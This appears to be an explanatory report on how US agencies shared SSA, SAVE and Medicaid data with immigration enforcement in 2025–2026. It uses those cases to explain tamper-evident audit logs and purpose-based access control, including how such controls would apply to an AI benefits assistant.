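A 2026 executive order requires Homeland Security to compile a list of the adult citizens living in each state and send it to that state. In a bulk search, a state chooses whom to ask about, but under this order Homeland Security would start with the whole adult population. States don't have to use the lists. A federal court in Massachusetts blocked the plan for the midterms in the states that had sued, but the Supreme Court suspended that ruling in August because it thought the states probably had no right to sue (*Trump v. California*, 2026).

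In a September 2026 letter, Senator Padilla's office (2026) passed on claims by an anonymous whistleblower at the branch of Homeland Security that runs SAVE. The whistleblower alleged that managers had moved fraud investigators to an "Unlawful Voter Initiative" and told them to investigate 40 suspected noncitizen voters a day, or one every 12 minutes. Staff were also allegedly under pressure to create law enforcement records that were likely to be false. The letter does not establish that these people's names came from SAVE, and nobody has tested the claims in court.

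A later administration might find the new system hard to switch off. During the League's case, the government entered consent decrees (settlements that a judge can enforce) in other federal courts, then argued that a ruling against SAVE could interfere with them. Sooknanan rejected the argument and questioned whether the government had acted in good faith. Consent decrees normally bind later administrations too, so one that wanted to end bulk searches might first need permission from those courts.

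### Living people in the file of the dead

In April 2025, a month before the new SAVE launched, SSA added more than 6,000 living immigrants to its file of dead people. The Associated Press reported that officials wanted to push the immigrants to leave the country. SSA could do this just by changing its own records, without giving ICE anyone's address.

SSA keeps the file so that it can stop paying pensions to people who have died, and it shares death records with other agencies and with businesses that want to prevent fraud. A false entry spreads the same way. An employer may be unable to confirm the person's Social Security number, a bank may freeze their account, and a benefits office may stop a payment. This can happen without any of them knowing that immigration enforcement is involved. The new SAVE could add to the damage because "Deceased" is one of its standard responses.

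A rule against disclosing SSA records to Homeland Security would not have prevented this, because Homeland Security could send the names to SSA. Access controls would not necessarily have helped either, because SSA routinely records deaths and some of its staff need permission to do so. The software could have blocked any death entry that lacked a certificate or a report from a relative or funeral director, but someone inside the agency would have controlled that check too. The Washington Post reported that a senior technology executive, Greg Pearre, objected to the plan and that the agency removed him from his office.

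People falsely listed as dead can have the record corrected by taking proof of identity to a local Social Security office, but an immigrant who fears arrest may not want to enter a federal building.

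## Audit logs at the Social Security Administration

SAVE was an official programme with a signed agreement, so the people who challenged it in court knew roughly what had changed. It was much harder to establish what the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) did inside SSA. President Trump created DOGE on 20 January 2025 to modernise federal technology, and he told agency heads to give its central office full and prompt access to their unclassified records. A DOGE team was soon working at SSA. The agency could later determine roughly when one team member had last searched a database on a particular morning, but not what data the team had shared through an outside server.

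### What the chief data officer alleged

In February 2025, two unions and a retirees' group sued over DOGE's access to SSA data. On 20 March, Judge Ellen Hollander of the federal district court in Maryland temporarily barred SSA from giving the DOGE team personal data. She renewed the ban in April, and the Supreme Court suspended it on 6 June, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration*.

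Charles Borges had become SSA's chief data officer that January. His job required him to know who could use SSA's data, but he learned mainly from colleagues and internal documents about the events he reported. His lawyers set out his account in the Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Charles Borges* (2025), which they sent to Congress on 26 August.

Borges alleged that in March DOGE staff received accounts outside the normal approval process, with "equipment PIN" access. Such a PIN identifies a machine, so a log might not show who used it. He also said that on the evening of Friday 21 March, the day after the court order, system administrators received instructions to restore access for two DOGE employees. The new access covered 42 profiles, or sets of permissions, and exceeded what the two had before. Garcia (2026), a senior House Democrat, described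 this as a direct violation of the order. On 24 March, SSA's security office revoked the profiles that lacked proper requests.

The most serious allegation concerned the Numident, SSA's master file of everyone who has applied for a Social Security card. On 10 June, four days after the Supreme Court's decision, a DOGE staff member asked for a cloud environment that could hold a copy. A career official warned that unauthorised access would have a "catastrophic impact" and recommended against using real data. SSA's infrastructure staff normally run such environments, but the DOGE group wanted to run this one itself. Michael Russo, a former chief information officer, approved the copy on 25 June. In July Aram Moghaddassi, who had come from DOGE and now held Russo's old post, accepted "all risks" in writing.

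Colleagues told Borges that "no verified audit or oversight mechanisms existed" for the environment. Cloud providers usually record some account activity automatically, so there may have been logs that only the DOGE group could read. Borges complained that nobody outside the group could check whether the copy had been stolen, though he did not claim that it had been. He was one of several whistleblowers whose accounts reached the Democratic staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

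### What the agency denied

SSA replied that the data were in "a long-standing environment" walled off from the internet, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). On 16 September, SSA commissioner Bisignano (2025) told the Senate Finance Committee that nobody had accessed or shared the Numident "in any unauthorized fashion". He wrote that SSA monitored the server continuously and had followed its usual process. He denied that SSA had ever moved the Numident to a private cloud server within its Amazon service.

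These accounts disagree about whether SSA made a new copy and whether anyone independent monitored it. An outside examiner could probably settle both questions by inspecting the cloud accounts, but nobody has published such an examination.

Borges and SSA disagree less about whether the copy was authorised. Borges's own documents show that senior officials approved it. Once the chief information officer has approved a use, SSA can call it authorised, and software that searches a log for unauthorised access would not flag it.

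### What the Justice Department admitted

On 6 January 2026 Bisignano repeated his assurance to a group of senators. Ten days later the Justice Department filed a correction in the lawsuit, and Swift (2026), a lawyer for the plaintiffs, forwarded the correction to the appeals court. SSA had found the problems in records it obtained from October 2025 onwards.

| Event in 2025 | What SSA could establish | What it could not |
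|---|---|---|
| 3 March: a DOGE team member emails an encrypted file to Homeland Security | The date and recipients, who included a senior DOGE adviser | The exact contents, probably names and addresses of about 1,000 people, and whether the adviser had the password |
| 7 to 17 March: the team shares data through Cloudflare, an outside company whose server SSA had not approved | The dates | Which data, and whether they are still there |
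| 24 March: a team member searches the Numident despite the court order | The last search, at about 9:30 a.m. | Nothing listed |
| 26 March to 2 April: a team member has access to ten sets of tables with personal data | The person never used it to search for or view personal data | Nothing listed |
| 9 April to 11 June: a team member has a call centre profile | The dates | Whether the person saw personal data |

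SSA could track data use best in its data warehouse, where it could even establish that someone had not used their access, and worst once data had left its systems. With the call centre profile, the data stayed in SSA's systems, but the agency still could not tell whether the person had looked at them.

On 24 March 2025 the acting commissioner swore in a declaration that SSA had revoked the team's access that day. SSA had done so at about noon, but the declaration did not mention that morning's searches. The court learned of them almost ten months later.

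The correction does not mention the June copy of the Numident, although American Oversight's *What Did DOGE Do With Your Data?* says the filing "seemingly confirmed" what Borges alleged. The correction does support part of his account of March, because a DOGE team member still had access four days after the court order.

The Justice Department also disclosed a "Voter Data Agreement". A political advocacy group that hoped to find fraud and overturn election results in some states had asked two members of the team to analyse voter rolls. One of them signed the agreement as an SSA employee and returned it on 24 March. SSA found out in November, during an unrelated review, and referred the matter for possible violations of the Hatch Act, which restricts political activity by federal employees.

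According to Bisignano (2026), the man who signed was SSA's acting chief information officer, who left in June 2025. For part of that spring, he ran the computer systems that might have exposed him. SSA searched its electronic records, read a year of the team's emails and copied the contents of computers. It found no evidence that data had reached the advocacy group. This is fairly good evidence that no data was sent by email or from the computers it copied, but weaker evidence about Cloudflare, because SSA does not know what the team put there.

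### Later investigations

In March 2026 SSA's inspector general told Congress that the office was reviewing a complaint about a former DOGE employee, according to NPR's *The government is investigating new claims that DOGE misused Social Security data* (2026). The Washington Post (2026) reported that an anonymous whistleblower alleged that the man, a software engineer, had told colleagues at his next job that he had two restricted SSA databases, at least one of them on a thumb drive. In a statement reproduced by Rep. Larson's office, SSA said that it, the man and his new employer had all "strongly refuted" the allegation. Nobody has publicly established whether it is true.

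On 10 April the federal appeals court in Richmond lifted Hollander's injunction because the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm, but it called the January admissions "alarming" and let the parties bring more evidence. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland (2026) recounts this ruling in an order allowing the plaintiffs to demand documents and testimony. The government argued in the Social Security Administration's *Motion to Rescind or Stay Court’s April 14 Order as Improvidently Granted* (2026) that the case was moot because SSA no longer had a DOGE team. On 26 June, Hollander (2026) refused to withdraw the order.

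In July, Democratic senators Whitehouse and Wyden (2026) complained that SSA had still not determined with certainty what the encrypted file contained or what had gone to Cloudflare. They asked whether the agency had examined every device, account and outside service the DOGE staff had used. SSA's February letter had described a narrower search, of computers used by the people named in the case.

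The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, met similar obstacles at the six other agencies covered in its September report, *DOGE* (2026). Four reported that their DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems, but did not give GAO enough information to confirm how much access the teams had. The other two did not answer its questions about access. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that two agencies disputed GAO's authority to investigate.

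GAO learned more where agencies gave it records. At the Treasury, it found that one DOGE employee had accidentally received permission to alter data in a payment system, but it found no sign of any changes. At the National Labor Relations Board, GAO checked DOGE accounts against sign-in logs and found no evidence that the team had entered the systems GAO asked about. That finding covers only 16 April to 25 July 2025, because the board's inspector general was investigating the earlier period.

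### How a tamper-evident log works

GAO found in 2023 that SSA fell short of a federal requirement on logging, according to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity failures leave US Social Security data at risk*. Even a complete log is of limited use if the people it records can edit it. A tamper-evident log lets an outsider detect such edits, though it can't prevent them.

It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

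In a simple version, the software hashes each entry together with the code of the entry before it. Suppose the benefits assistant's log has four entries. The codes here are invented, and real ones typically have 64 characters.

| Entry | Original code | Code after someone deletes entry 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Caseworker opens one file | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. Director's aide searches all files | b904 | b904 |
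| 3. Director's aide exports 31,400 addresses | 2fa8 | Deleted |
| 4. Caseworker closes the file | e53d | 61c7 |

The software originally calculated the code for entry 4 from that entry and entry 3's code, 2fa8. Without entry 3, it has to use entry 2's code, b904, and the result is 61c7. An administrator can recalculate all the codes after a deletion, so the shortened log will look consistent to anyone who sees only the agency's copy.

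The agency therefore sends the last code, e53d, to an outside witness, such as a court or a state auditor, as soon as it has recorded the fourth entry. This code is the log's fingerprint. If an auditor later recalculates it from the log and gets 61c7, the agency must have changed something. The witness can't learn anything about any family from the code, whether it is four characters long or 64.

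Checking one entry in a chain is slow because the auditor must also work through every entry after it. A tree of hashes is faster. The software hashes the four entries separately to get A, B, C and D. It hashes A and B together to get a hash for the left half of the tree, and C and D together to get one for the right half. Then it hashes those two together to get the root, which becomes the fingerprint.

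To prove that the export is in the log, the agency gives the auditor entry 3, the code D and the code for the left half. The auditor hashes the entry to get C, combines C with D, combines that with the code for the left half, and compares the result with the root that the witness holds. The auditor never sees the other three entries.

Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. Proving that one entry is in the log takes three hashes if the log has eight entries and four if it has sixteen. For a million entries, it takes about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, that proof is about 640 bytes.

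The root also changes when the agency adds entries honestly, so the witness needs a way to tell additions from deletions. If the log grows from four entries to eight, the old root covers the left half of the new tree. The agency sends the new root and the code for the right half. The witness combines the old root with that code and checks that the result matches the new root. If someone had deleted entry 3, the agency could not pass this test.

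Web browsers rely on public logs of this kind to help detect fraudulent website certificates. If a benefits agency sends the fingerprint only once a day, an administrator has up to a day to delete an entry unnoticed. The witness can't restore a deleted entry from a fingerprint, so someone outside the agency should keep an encrypted copy of the log. Using several witnesses who compare fingerprints is safer, because the agency could otherwise show one log to the witness and another to the auditor.

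### What the log still misses

No public evidence suggests that anyone at SSA deleted log entries. A tamper-evident log would have let SSA show whether any had been deleted, but it would not have revealed what went to Cloudflare or what the encrypted file contained.

An audit log covers only activity on the system that writes it. It can record that someone copied the Numident, but not later searches of a copy on a thumb drive. The cloud environment that Borges described raises the same problem inside the agency, because the people who used the copy would also have administered the accounts.

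Administrators may also be able to turn logging off before they read a file. The hashes would reveal a removed entry, but not one that the software never wrote. Engineers can make the software write an entry every minute, so that a gap is obvious. They can also keep the decryption keys on a separate machine that unlocks a file only after recording the request. This helps only if no administrator controls both machines.

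Finally, users who must state a purpose can lie about it. If a user types "fraud review", the log shows only that the user typed those words. SSA told the court that its DOGE team was looking for fraud, waste and abuse. The agency later found that two members had also been in contact with a group that wanted to overturn election results.

### Whether logs deter

Supporters of audit logs argue that people behave better when someone can trace what they do. Consistent with this, the SSA employee who had access to ten sets of tables in late March had been told about the court order and never used the access to look at personal data. But that person may not have needed to. Only days earlier, a colleague had searched the Numident in a system that kept records, which SSA later used to establish the approximate time of the search.

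An audit log probably deters a clerk who is tempted to look up her former husband's records, because her manager can discipline her. It may also help an administrator resist an improper order, since they can reply that the log will show who carried it out. It should deter people much less if they expect their superiors to protect them. According to American Oversight, the whistleblower in the thumb-drive case alleged that the engineer expected a presidential pardon if his actions turned out to be illegal.

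Someone also has to read the log in time to act on it. SSA discovered the voter agreement about five months after the acting chief information officer had left. Borges was responsible for overseeing the data, but he said the agency's lawyers had advised staff not to answer his questions. SSA's head of security reports to the commissioner, and the president can remove an inspector general. GAO can publish its findings, but it can't order an agency to stop. Whitehouse and Wyden belong to the minority party, so they can write letters but can't issue a subpoena on their own. A judge can order an agency to stop, but only after someone sues, and plaintiffs usually need to know something about the misuse to sue.

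When SSA's own leaders order a use outside a system's purpose, the audit log will show authorised employees following orders. *Whistleblower Alleges Social Security Records Targeted in Immigration Push* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that a former senior SSA official alleged in June 2026 that Trump administration officials had discussed adding millions of living people to SSA's file of the dead. *Senators push Bisignano on DOGE’s SSA moves after ‘inadequate responses’* (Bracken, 2026) puts the number at 2.7 million. If SSA had done this, a perfect log would have contained 2.7 million properly authorised entries. The log would not have prevented any of them, though an outside reader might have noticed the sudden rise in recorded deaths and alerted a court.

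A tamper-evident log is more useful if power changes hands again, because it can preserve evidence until a later government, court or Congress is willing to act on it. Officials who expect to lose the next election therefore have more reason to fear it than those who expect to stay.

### Logging the benefits assistant

The new director's aide might ask the benefits assistant which households probably include someone without legal status. To answer, the assistant would make tool calls, which are requests to other software, such as a database search, and it might open all 400,000 files. If the log records only which files were opened, this search could look like the nightly run that updates the summaries.

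The audit log should give the prompt, the tool calls and any export the same job number, so that a reader can trace a request from prompt to export. It should also record the person responsible, the search terms, how many files the assistant opened and what it returned, whether that was a list of names or a count of households by street.

Logging only prompts is not enough, because the director could have the question added to the assistant's standing instructions, which caseworkers never see. The nightly run would then put a guess about legal status in every summary. The log should also record each change to those instructions, the model, users' permissions and the logging itself.

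For each export, the log should record the destination and the number of households included. The agency should also keep a readable copy of the file from before encryption, under a key that an outside body holds, to avoid SSA's problem of having a file it could not open.

Somebody has to review the audit logs. If caseworkers open 2,000 files a day and each file opened creates five entries, a reviewer who spends ten seconds on each entry would need nearly 28 hours to read one day's log. It would be more practical to alert an outside auditor whenever a job exports the records of more than, say, 100 households. The auditor could also use a language model to look for subtler patterns.

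The log could itself be used for surveillance. It might contain the aide's list, or thousands of questions from caseworkers, such as whether a child's mother has a valid visa. A new director who could not search the files might search the log instead. It would also show which caseworkers often helped immigrant families and which stopped using the assistant after the new orders arrived.

One remedy is to put only hashes in the tree and keep the text in a separate encrypted store, with the key held outside the agency. The agency could then delete old text without breaking the tree. It would need to add a secret random number to each entry before hashing it, because there are only a billion possible Social Security numbers and a computer can quickly try them all. The random number would be stored with the text and deleted with it.

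The agency would still have to choose how long to keep the text. Deleting everything after 90 days would leave less for a new director to search. But SSA began to find its DOGE team's March activity in records it obtained in October or later, so a 90-day limit could have destroyed the evidence before anyone looked.

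## Access controls on Medicaid data

Access control software can block an action, so it might prevent misuse that an audit log would only record afterwards. Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, is a large and recent test. States run it under the supervision of the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), a part of HHS that collects patient records from every state. In July 2025 CMS allowed ICE staff to view those records but not download them. Six months later CMS sent ICE a file on millions of people, and by July 2026 ICE could not guarantee that it had found all the copies.

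### Roles, attributes and purposes

Many organisations use role-based access control, which David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn of the US standards agency NIST set out in 1992. An administrator attaches permissions to roles, such as caseworker or auditor, and gives each employee a role. If a caseworker moves to the press office, the administrator changes her role and she can no longer open case files.

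Attribute-based access control also uses facts about the user, the record and the circumstances to decide whether to allow access. The benefits agency might let a caseworker open a file only if the family lives in her county, she is at an office computer and it is a working day. These rules can be very precise, but they work only if the database holds the facts they refer to.

A caseworker who passes all these checks may still want the file for a bad reason. In 2002 Rakesh Agrawal and three colleagues at IBM proposed "Hippocratic databases", named after the oath that doctors take. These would store the purposes for which data was collected alongside the data, and check each query against them. In 2005 Ji-Won Byun, Elisa Bertino and Ninghui Li of Purdue University developed the idea in detail as purpose-based access control.

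The basic rule is short. Each record *r* has a set of allowed purposes, A(*r*), and anyone who requests the record must state a purpose, *p*. The software grants the request only if

*p* ∈ A(*r*)

which means that the stated purpose is in the record's set.

In the Purdue version, purposes form a tree, with general ones at the top and specific ones below. Permission for a general purpose covers everything beneath it, so a record open for "administration" is also open for "sending letters". A record can also have prohibited purposes, which override the permitted ones. The software blocks access for any prohibited purpose and for any purpose above or below it in the tree. Blocking the purposes above stops a user from getting round a ban on "marketing" by stating a broader purpose, such as "general business". Users can also state only the purposes their role allows.

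Commercial products now offer versions of all three methods. Common databases such as PostgreSQL can limit a user to particular rows, and cloud companies sell tools that grant access according to labels on the data and the user. Palantir, the American data analytics company whose software ICE uses, presents purpose-based access control as a feature of its Foundry platform. Users request data for a stated purpose, and someone responsible for the data approves or refuses the request. Foundry can also prompt users for a reason before sensitive actions such as downloading a file.

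"Our customers control their own data and manage access to that data," Palantir said in a statement quoted in NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*. When the customer using its software is a government agency, that control passes to each new leadership.

### Who edits the policy table

Suppose the benefits assistant uses purpose-based access control with this table.

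| Data | Allowed purposes |
|---|---|
| Address | Payment, letters, fraud checks |
| Income | Eligibility, fraud checks |
| Immigration status | Eligibility, fraud checks |

A list that combines addresses with immigration status should be available only for purposes that both rows allow, which here leaves fraud checks.

The new director's aide asks the assistant for the addresses of households in which someone lacks legal status, and gives the purpose as "immigration enforcement". The software refuses because neither row includes that purpose. The director then tells the administrator to add it to both rows, which takes about a minute. The software, still working correctly, now grants the same request for all 400,000 households, including those that applied when the table ruled out that purpose.

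If the agency uses a tree of purposes, the administrator can open the same records without changing the table by adding "referral to Homeland Security" under "fraud checks". An auditor who compares the old and new tables will see no difference.

The aide could also type "fraud checks". Like an audit log, the software cannot verify that a stated purpose is true. It can only check that the purpose is in the table and that the user's role allows it. These checks stop a receptionist from claiming to investigate fraud, but not an aide whom the director has just assigned to the fraud team.

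A language model could make it harder to lie about why data is needed by comparing the stated purpose with the data requested. Fraud checks usually involve income and payments, so a request for addresses and immigration status, sorted by street, would look odd. But the director would control that model too.

The assistant needs to read every file to write its summaries. If it does this through its own account, anyone who can ask it a question in effect has that account's access. To prevent this, the agency would have to pass each user's identity and purpose to the database along with the question, so that the database applies that user's permissions. Each summary would also need the same restrictions as the records behind it.

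The agency could protect the table by requiring a second approval, from the state auditor, before anyone edits the table or the tree. It could also apply new purposes only to data collected after the change. A director could cancel either rule if it were only office policy, so the legislature would need to put both in statute. A tamper-evident log would preserve evidence of an edit but would not prevent it.

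### What the government told patients

For years, official websites told immigrants they could safely apply for health coverage. According to *Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, CMS stated that it "won't use any immigration status you share with us" for immigration enforcement. ICE had made a similar commitment in an October 2013 memo.

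People without legal status cannot enrol in federally funded Medicaid, but the programme pays hospitals for treating them in an emergency. States report these payments and the patients' details to CMS, which therefore holds records on many people whom ICE would like to find.

CMS began sharing Medicaid data with ICE in June 2025. Some CMS staff tried to block the transfers, but advisers to Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. overruled them, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Federal Judge Blocks HHS from Sharing Medicaid Data with ICE*. The sharing needed cooperation from someone on the staff that ran the database, but the staff worked for the people who wanted the data shared.

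The earlier promise may also have been weaker than it looked. Under Section 1360(b) of the immigration code, agencies "shall" give Homeland Security information about noncitizens' identity and location on request. Judge Vince Chhabria, who heard the states' lawsuit over the sharing, doubted that CMS could have kept its policy against Homeland Security's wishes. If he was right, patients' protection since at least 2013 had depended on ICE choosing not to request the data.

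Fear of immigration enforcement was already keeping people from medical care. In a 2025 survey by KFF and the *New York Times*, 14 per cent of immigrant adults said that they or a relative had avoided medical care since January because of immigration concerns. Among those who were probably undocumented, 48 per cent said so. KFF did the survey before CMS gave public notice of its new policy, so the figures reflect fear of immigration enforcement generally more than fear of data sharing.

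### Looking without downloading

On 9 July 2025 CMS and ICE signed an agreement that gave ICE direct access to databases on more than 78 million people, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*. The HIPAA Journal reported that ICE officials could view but not download the data from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. until 9 September 2025. The California Department of Health Care Services, which runs the state's Medicaid programme, gave the end date as 9 September 2026. The earlier date may mark the end of the first access period, since KFF found that selected ICE employees were to have access for renewable two-month periods.

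The agreement's attribute rules covered who could log in, at what hours, for how long and whether they could save anything. But no rule limited whose records users could open, so ICE was not restricted to the records of noncitizens or to those of people without legal status. The agreement listed names, addresses, Social Security numbers, ethnicity and race among the data ICE would receive. It also mentioned bank account numbers and internet addresses as useful for finding people.

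A ban on downloading limits the damage. An officer who spends two minutes on each patient can copy 240 addresses in an eight-hour day, or about 10,500 in the 44 working days between 9 July and 9 September. ICE would have needed more than 7,000 officers to copy the addresses of all 78 million people in that time. But an AI agent that can operate a computer could copy addresses much faster than an officer reading the screen, unless CMS also capped the number of records each account could open.

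Twenty states sued, and on 12 August Chhabria blocked the sharing of their data. He wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) that CMS appeared to have given ICE "unfettered access to all information about all Medicaid patients". He saw nothing inherently unlawful in Homeland Security getting data from HHS. But agencies must give reasons when they abandon a policy that people have relied on, and he found no sign that the two departments had considered the effect on Medicaid or a narrower arrangement, such as giving ICE only the addresses of people in the country illegally.

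The order was to last until 14 days after the agencies completed a proper decision-making process, unless the lawsuit ended first. Kentucky and Wisconsin joined the case and got the same protection in September, bringing the number of states to 22. Chhabria noted that the states could presumably have asked him to suspend the policy nationwide, but they had asked him only to protect their own data. The order did not protect patients in the other 28 states.

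### A rule the database could not apply

The agencies finished the documents explaining their reasoning in November 2025. ICE decided that the expectations of people without legal status deserved "little to no weight", and CMS adopted the same analysis. Judge Chhabria called the documents "hardly masterpieces" but accepted them for basic information about people unlawfully in the country.

The states argued that a right to request data did not give CMS the power to disclose it. Chhabria answered that Homeland Security's right would be meaningless if other agencies could refuse its requests. Section 1360(b) supports him better than section 1373 supports the government's position on SAVE, because section 1360(b) orders agencies to provide the information, while section 1373 forbids obstruction. Section 1360(b) covers only federal agencies, so the director in the benefits example could not use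 it to get access to a state's own files.

In its order of 29 December, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let CMS share data from the 22 states on three conditions:

- the data come from Medicaid
- they concern only noncitizens who are not lawfully living in the United States
- they reveal only those people's citizenship and immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number

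CMS could not share this information at all if it could not separate it from data about anyone else. The judge had in effect written an attribute-based access rule, but the main Medicaid database, T-MSIS, seems to lack the attribute the rule depends on.

KFF examined the version of T-MSIS available to researchers, which marks some patients as eligible only for emergency treatment. This group includes people without legal status, but also green card holders who have not finished the usual five-year wait for full Medicaid and people with other kinds of lawful status, so the marker alone does not show who lacks legal status. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Medicaid Data Sharing Crisis* (2026) made the same point about the files HHS receives, since patients do not have to disclose their status to get emergency care. CMS may hold more data than researchers can see, but it has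 not publicly identified a field that would distinguish these patients.

The table applies three possible filters to five hypothetical patients.

| Patient | Noncitizens | Emergency care only | ICE's list of final removal orders | May CMS share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen | Left out | Left out | Left out | No |
| Green card holder for twelve years | Selected | Left out | Left out | No |
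| Green card holder for two years | Selected | Selected | Left out | No |
| Person who overstayed a visa, with no removal order | Selected | Selected | Left out | Yes |
| Person with a final removal order and no protection from removal | Selected | Selected | Selected | Yes |

The filter for noncitizens selects two people whose data CMS must keep, and the emergency filter still selects one. ICE's list includes no such person here, but it misses the person who overstayed a visa. The list can also be wrong when an immigration judge orders a person's removal but forbids the government to send them to a country where they would face persecution. The states wanted these people protected, while the government said that anyone with a final removal order was not lawfully resident.

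The emergency category has probably become even less useful since 1 October 2026, when refugees and some other lawful immigrants began to lose full Medicaid. KFF expected the change to increase lawful immigrants' share of the emergency group. The Congressional Budget Office expected it to leave 100,000 more immigrants uninsured by 2034, according to *US Poised To Boot Legal Immigrants From Medicaid* (Galewitz, Jones and Boyd-Barrett, 2026).

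### The January file

On 7 January 2026, nine days after the ruling, CMS sent ICE a dataset on millions of people, including some who were in the country legally. Another dataset, about refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens.

The states spent more than two months asking whose data ICE was getting. Their *Plaintiffs' Motion to Enforce the Third Preliminary Injunction Order* (State of California, 2026) quotes the government's answers. In early February, the government's lawyers wrote that a green card or visa did not completely settle whether someone was legally present. Two weeks later, they said that ICE was "still trying to wrap its arms around" the difficult cases in "a large and complex data set" and had not put the data into any system its officers used.

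In March the lawyers said that ICE could filter the data down to people with final removal orders. But if ICE could do that after the transfer, it could have sent CMS the list of those people beforehand and asked for only their addresses. Instead, CMS had sent data about people "shown in the T-MSIS database as non-citizens", the broadest filter in the table. ICE's filter might have kept other patients out of its enforcement databases, but ICE had already received their records.

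On 26 March, the states asked Chhabria to enforce his order. Just before they filed, the government offered to delete the data that ICE had received since the December ruling. The states replied that the offer left out data ICE had received earlier. In April, the National Health Law Program (2026), an advocacy group, complained in its own lawsuit that the agencies had still not disclosed the full scope of the sharing.

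Adlin (2026), in *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight*, reported that the government agreed at a hearing on 30 April to temporarily stop using the 22 states' data for immigration enforcement. According to NPR, Chhabria warned the government's lawyers that the government would lose the use of the data if it could not handle them carefully enough. Kozminski (2026), in *Administration Update*, reported that in late May he barred HHS from sending Homeland Security any Medicaid data from the states that had sued, and barred Homeland Security from using the data it already had for immigration enforcement, until he clarified the December order.

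CMS then sent the file again. In July the Justice Department told the court that CMS had done so by accident while trying to share data from states outside the lawsuit. ICE said it had deleted this second copy without using it for law enforcement. A day later a wider search found that half a dozen users still had the January dataset. On 16 July the states revealed that ICE had also shared that dataset with Palantir.

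Access control could have prevented the accidental transfer. Medicaid data come from state agencies, so CMS should know which state supplied each record. Its software could have blocked any file to ICE that contained a record from one of the 22 states. Nobody at CMS claimed to want that transfer, so nobody would have had a reason to turn the check off. The check would also have stopped the first transfer if CMS had left it on after the December ruling, but CMS had decided to send that file.

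On 3 September Chhabria ruled that ICE could not have the Medicaid data of people with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. The government had wanted data on almost everyone without permanent status. That could include people with Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, which shields from deportation some immigrants who came as children, and people with Temporary Protected Status, which covers nationals of certain countries affected by war or disaster. Chhabria was sceptical about including either group, saying "They are here lawfully." But he was unsure how his order should apply to people with deferred action and told the two sides to agree on its scope, as Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reported.

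No agreement seems to have become public by early December 2026. The September ruling settled only part of the question, so it is unclear whether it ended the pause ordered in May. The lawsuit has not reached a final judgment.

### The map of possible targets

Palantir's involvement attracted attention partly because of another product it makes for ICE, Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement (ELITE). ELITE shows possible deportation targets on a map. An officer can open a dossier on each person and see a "confidence score" for their address. 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE* (January 2026), which includes a version of the guide, says the score uses data from HHS and other government agencies.

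ICE uses ELITE's map to find places where many people it might detain could live, according to an earlier 404 Media report quoted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. That report drew partly on law enforcement agents' testimony in an Oregon court. In 1942 the Army used census tables to find the blocks where Japanese Americans lived, but those tables had no names. With ELITE, an officer can go from a cluster on the map to a named person and an address.

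Medicaid addresses would be valuable for this, because patients who want letters about their coverage have a reason to keep their address current. The addresses could be less useful if the data are old. The T-MSIS data available to researchers are almost two years old, though CMS probably has newer data.

It is less certain that ELITE contains Medicaid records. *Palantir/ICE connections draw fire as questions raised about tool tracking Medicaid data* (Bove, 2026) states that it does. But 404 Media's description of the guide names HHS, which has addresses from sources other than Medicaid, including TANF and the records of adults who take in migrant children. EFF pointed out that HHS includes Medicaid. That makes Medicaid a plausible source but doesn't prove that ICE used it.

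The transfer to Palantir does not show whether the data entered a production system either. ICE sent the January dataset in a Microsoft Teams chat, which would be an unusual way to load millions of records into such a system. The government also told the states in February and March that the data were outside ICE's enforcement databases. ICE may have wanted help filtering the file, and Palantir says its employees see customers' data only to help integrate and analyse them. Still, the passages the states quoted from the government's letters did not mention Palantir, so the states had little reason to ask what it was doing with the file.

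Medicaid data could have reached ELITE in other ways. CMS shared data in June 2025, before any injunction, and the court's orders never covered the 28 states outside the lawsuit. An independent examiner could check this by tracing a sample of ELITE addresses to their sources, but no such examination has become public.

Neither Palantir nor Homeland Security answered Bove's questions about how ICE uses ELITE. In July Palantir told NPR that it had purged the dataset on the government's instructions. Homeland Security did not immediately respond to NPR about the transfer.

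### Copies that nobody can rule out

Access control works only while the data stay inside the system that enforces it. CMS can check the user, the time and the purpose whenever somebody opens a record in its database. Once CMS exports the records to an ordinary file, anyone who gets the file can open it at any time, copy it and send it to a contractor. ICE might apply its own access rules, but its leadership decides what they are.

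Some products encrypt an exported document and require permission from the sender's server each time someone opens it, so the sender can later cancel access. This works reasonably well for a confidential report that people only need to read. ICE wanted to combine the Medicaid data with its own records, which requires a readable copy, and the sender cannot cancel access to that copy.

Deletion is then hard to confirm, because verifying it means proving that no copy exists anywhere. For example, one employee might rename the January file, another might save only the Minnesota rows, and a third might sort the file by postal code. An investigator could look for these copies in several ways.

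| What the investigator searches for | What the search finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The file's name | Copies with the original name | The renamed copy |
| The file's hash | Exact copies under any name | The sorted copy and the Minnesota extract |
| A sample of Medicaid numbers | Sorted copies, and extracts that include those patients | Encrypted files, disconnected laptops, contractors' computers |

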